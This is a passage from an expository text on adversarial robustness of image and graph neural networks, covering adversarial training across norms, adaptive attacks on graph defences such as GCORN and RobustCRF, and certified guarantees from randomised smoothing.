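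Some of the robustness gained by training in one norm carries over to others. Wang, Li and colleagues trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but their best network was 14.2 percentage points more accurate under $\ell_2$ attacks and 12.9 points more accurate under $\ell_1$ attacks than earlier $\ell_\infty$-trained networks. Singh and colleagues' convolutional layers also helped more in norms not used in training than in the training norm. But *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and reports that testing in several norms exposed failures that testing in a single norm had missed, so accuracy in one norm doesn't establish robustness in general.

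### Why adversarial training seemed useless for graphs

Early studies found that adversarial training did little to protect graph networks against false links. In another 2023 paper, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues showed that part of the problem was how researchers had tested it. A network usually trains on the same graph that it later classifies, so it could become perfectly robust by memorising the unattacked graph and ignoring any links added afterwards, without learning anything useful about new graphs. Gosch and colleagues therefore tested networks on nodes that were absent during training. They also found that much of the improvement in earlier studies came from training on the network's own predicted labels rather than from the attacks.

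The choice of network mattered too. An ordinary graph convolutional network always combines neighbours using the fixed weights in $\hat A$, so adversarial training can only change what the network does with the result. Gosch and colleagues used more flexible networks that learn how much weight to give to information from each distance. These networks can learn to give a paper's own score more weight, which makes false links less harmful, as the averaging example showed.

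A new attack designed for training limits the number of edits at each node as well as in the whole graph. Without a limit per node, the attack could replace all of a node's links, and training could make the network over-robust, meaning that it keeps its prediction even when the edits have changed the correct answer. Together with other changes, this attack made adversarial training one of the best defences against false links.

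### Defences that fail against attacks designed for them

Many other graph defences had looked good because researchers had tested them only with attacks that weren't designed to get around them. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* examined seven popular defences using attacks adapted to each. Most did no better than an undefended network, or only slightly better. For example, a filter that removes links between papers with few words in common stops an attack that chooses links without regard to shared words. But an attacker who knows about the filter can link the target to papers on another subject that share enough words with it.

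An advantage of weight constraints is that part of their effect can be proved. Abbahaddou describes GCORN, a graph convolutional network whose training pushes its weight matrices towards being orthonormal. Orthonormal matrices can't lengthen any vector. If the matrices are exactly orthonormal and each word is a 0 or a 1, changing $k$ words can change the lead of one class over another by at most $\sqrt{2k}$, so a prediction with a lead of 5 is safe from any 12 word changes. The constraint also limits how much genuine words can raise a score, which makes large leads harder to reach. It doesn't limit the effect of a false link in the same way.

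Abbahaddou's other defence, RobustCRF, works with any trained graph network. It moves each prediction closer to those for similar graphs, because it assumes that small edits should rarely change the answer. An attacker who knows this could look for edits that also change the predictions for many of those similar graphs, so a convincing test would need to include this attack.

### What certificates guarantee

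The accuracies under attack given above are upper bounds on accuracy under the worst permitted attack, and certificates give lower bounds. The table has one example for each kind of model, but the data and the permitted changes differ too much to rank the models.

| Model and data | Changes covered | Proven result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, 3s and 7s | 0.25 per pixel | 1% correct |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | At least 65% correct |
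| Convolutional network with a denoiser, ImageNet | $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 | 26.8% correct |
| Graph network using a mean, Cora | Removing any links | 1,422 of 2,708 papers keep their predicted subject |

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack is the worst possible one against the linear classifier, so the 99% error rate it causes is the exact worst-case rate and needs no separate proof. For Gaussian-kernel machines, the certificates described earlier can be inconclusive.

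Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer to lower a provable limit on its error (*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, 2018). This training helps because the usual limits, such as the product of the layers' norms, are often far too loose for a network trained only for accuracy.

The convolutional result, from Shao and colleagues, uses randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct class wins with probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

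$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network's answer for a single image, and it holds only with high probability, because $p$ is an estimate from a limited number of copies.

Smoothing doesn't depend on the details of a network's layers, so it works for very large networks, but the distances it certifies are short. An attack that changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 moves the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 6.1, about twelve times the distance in the table.
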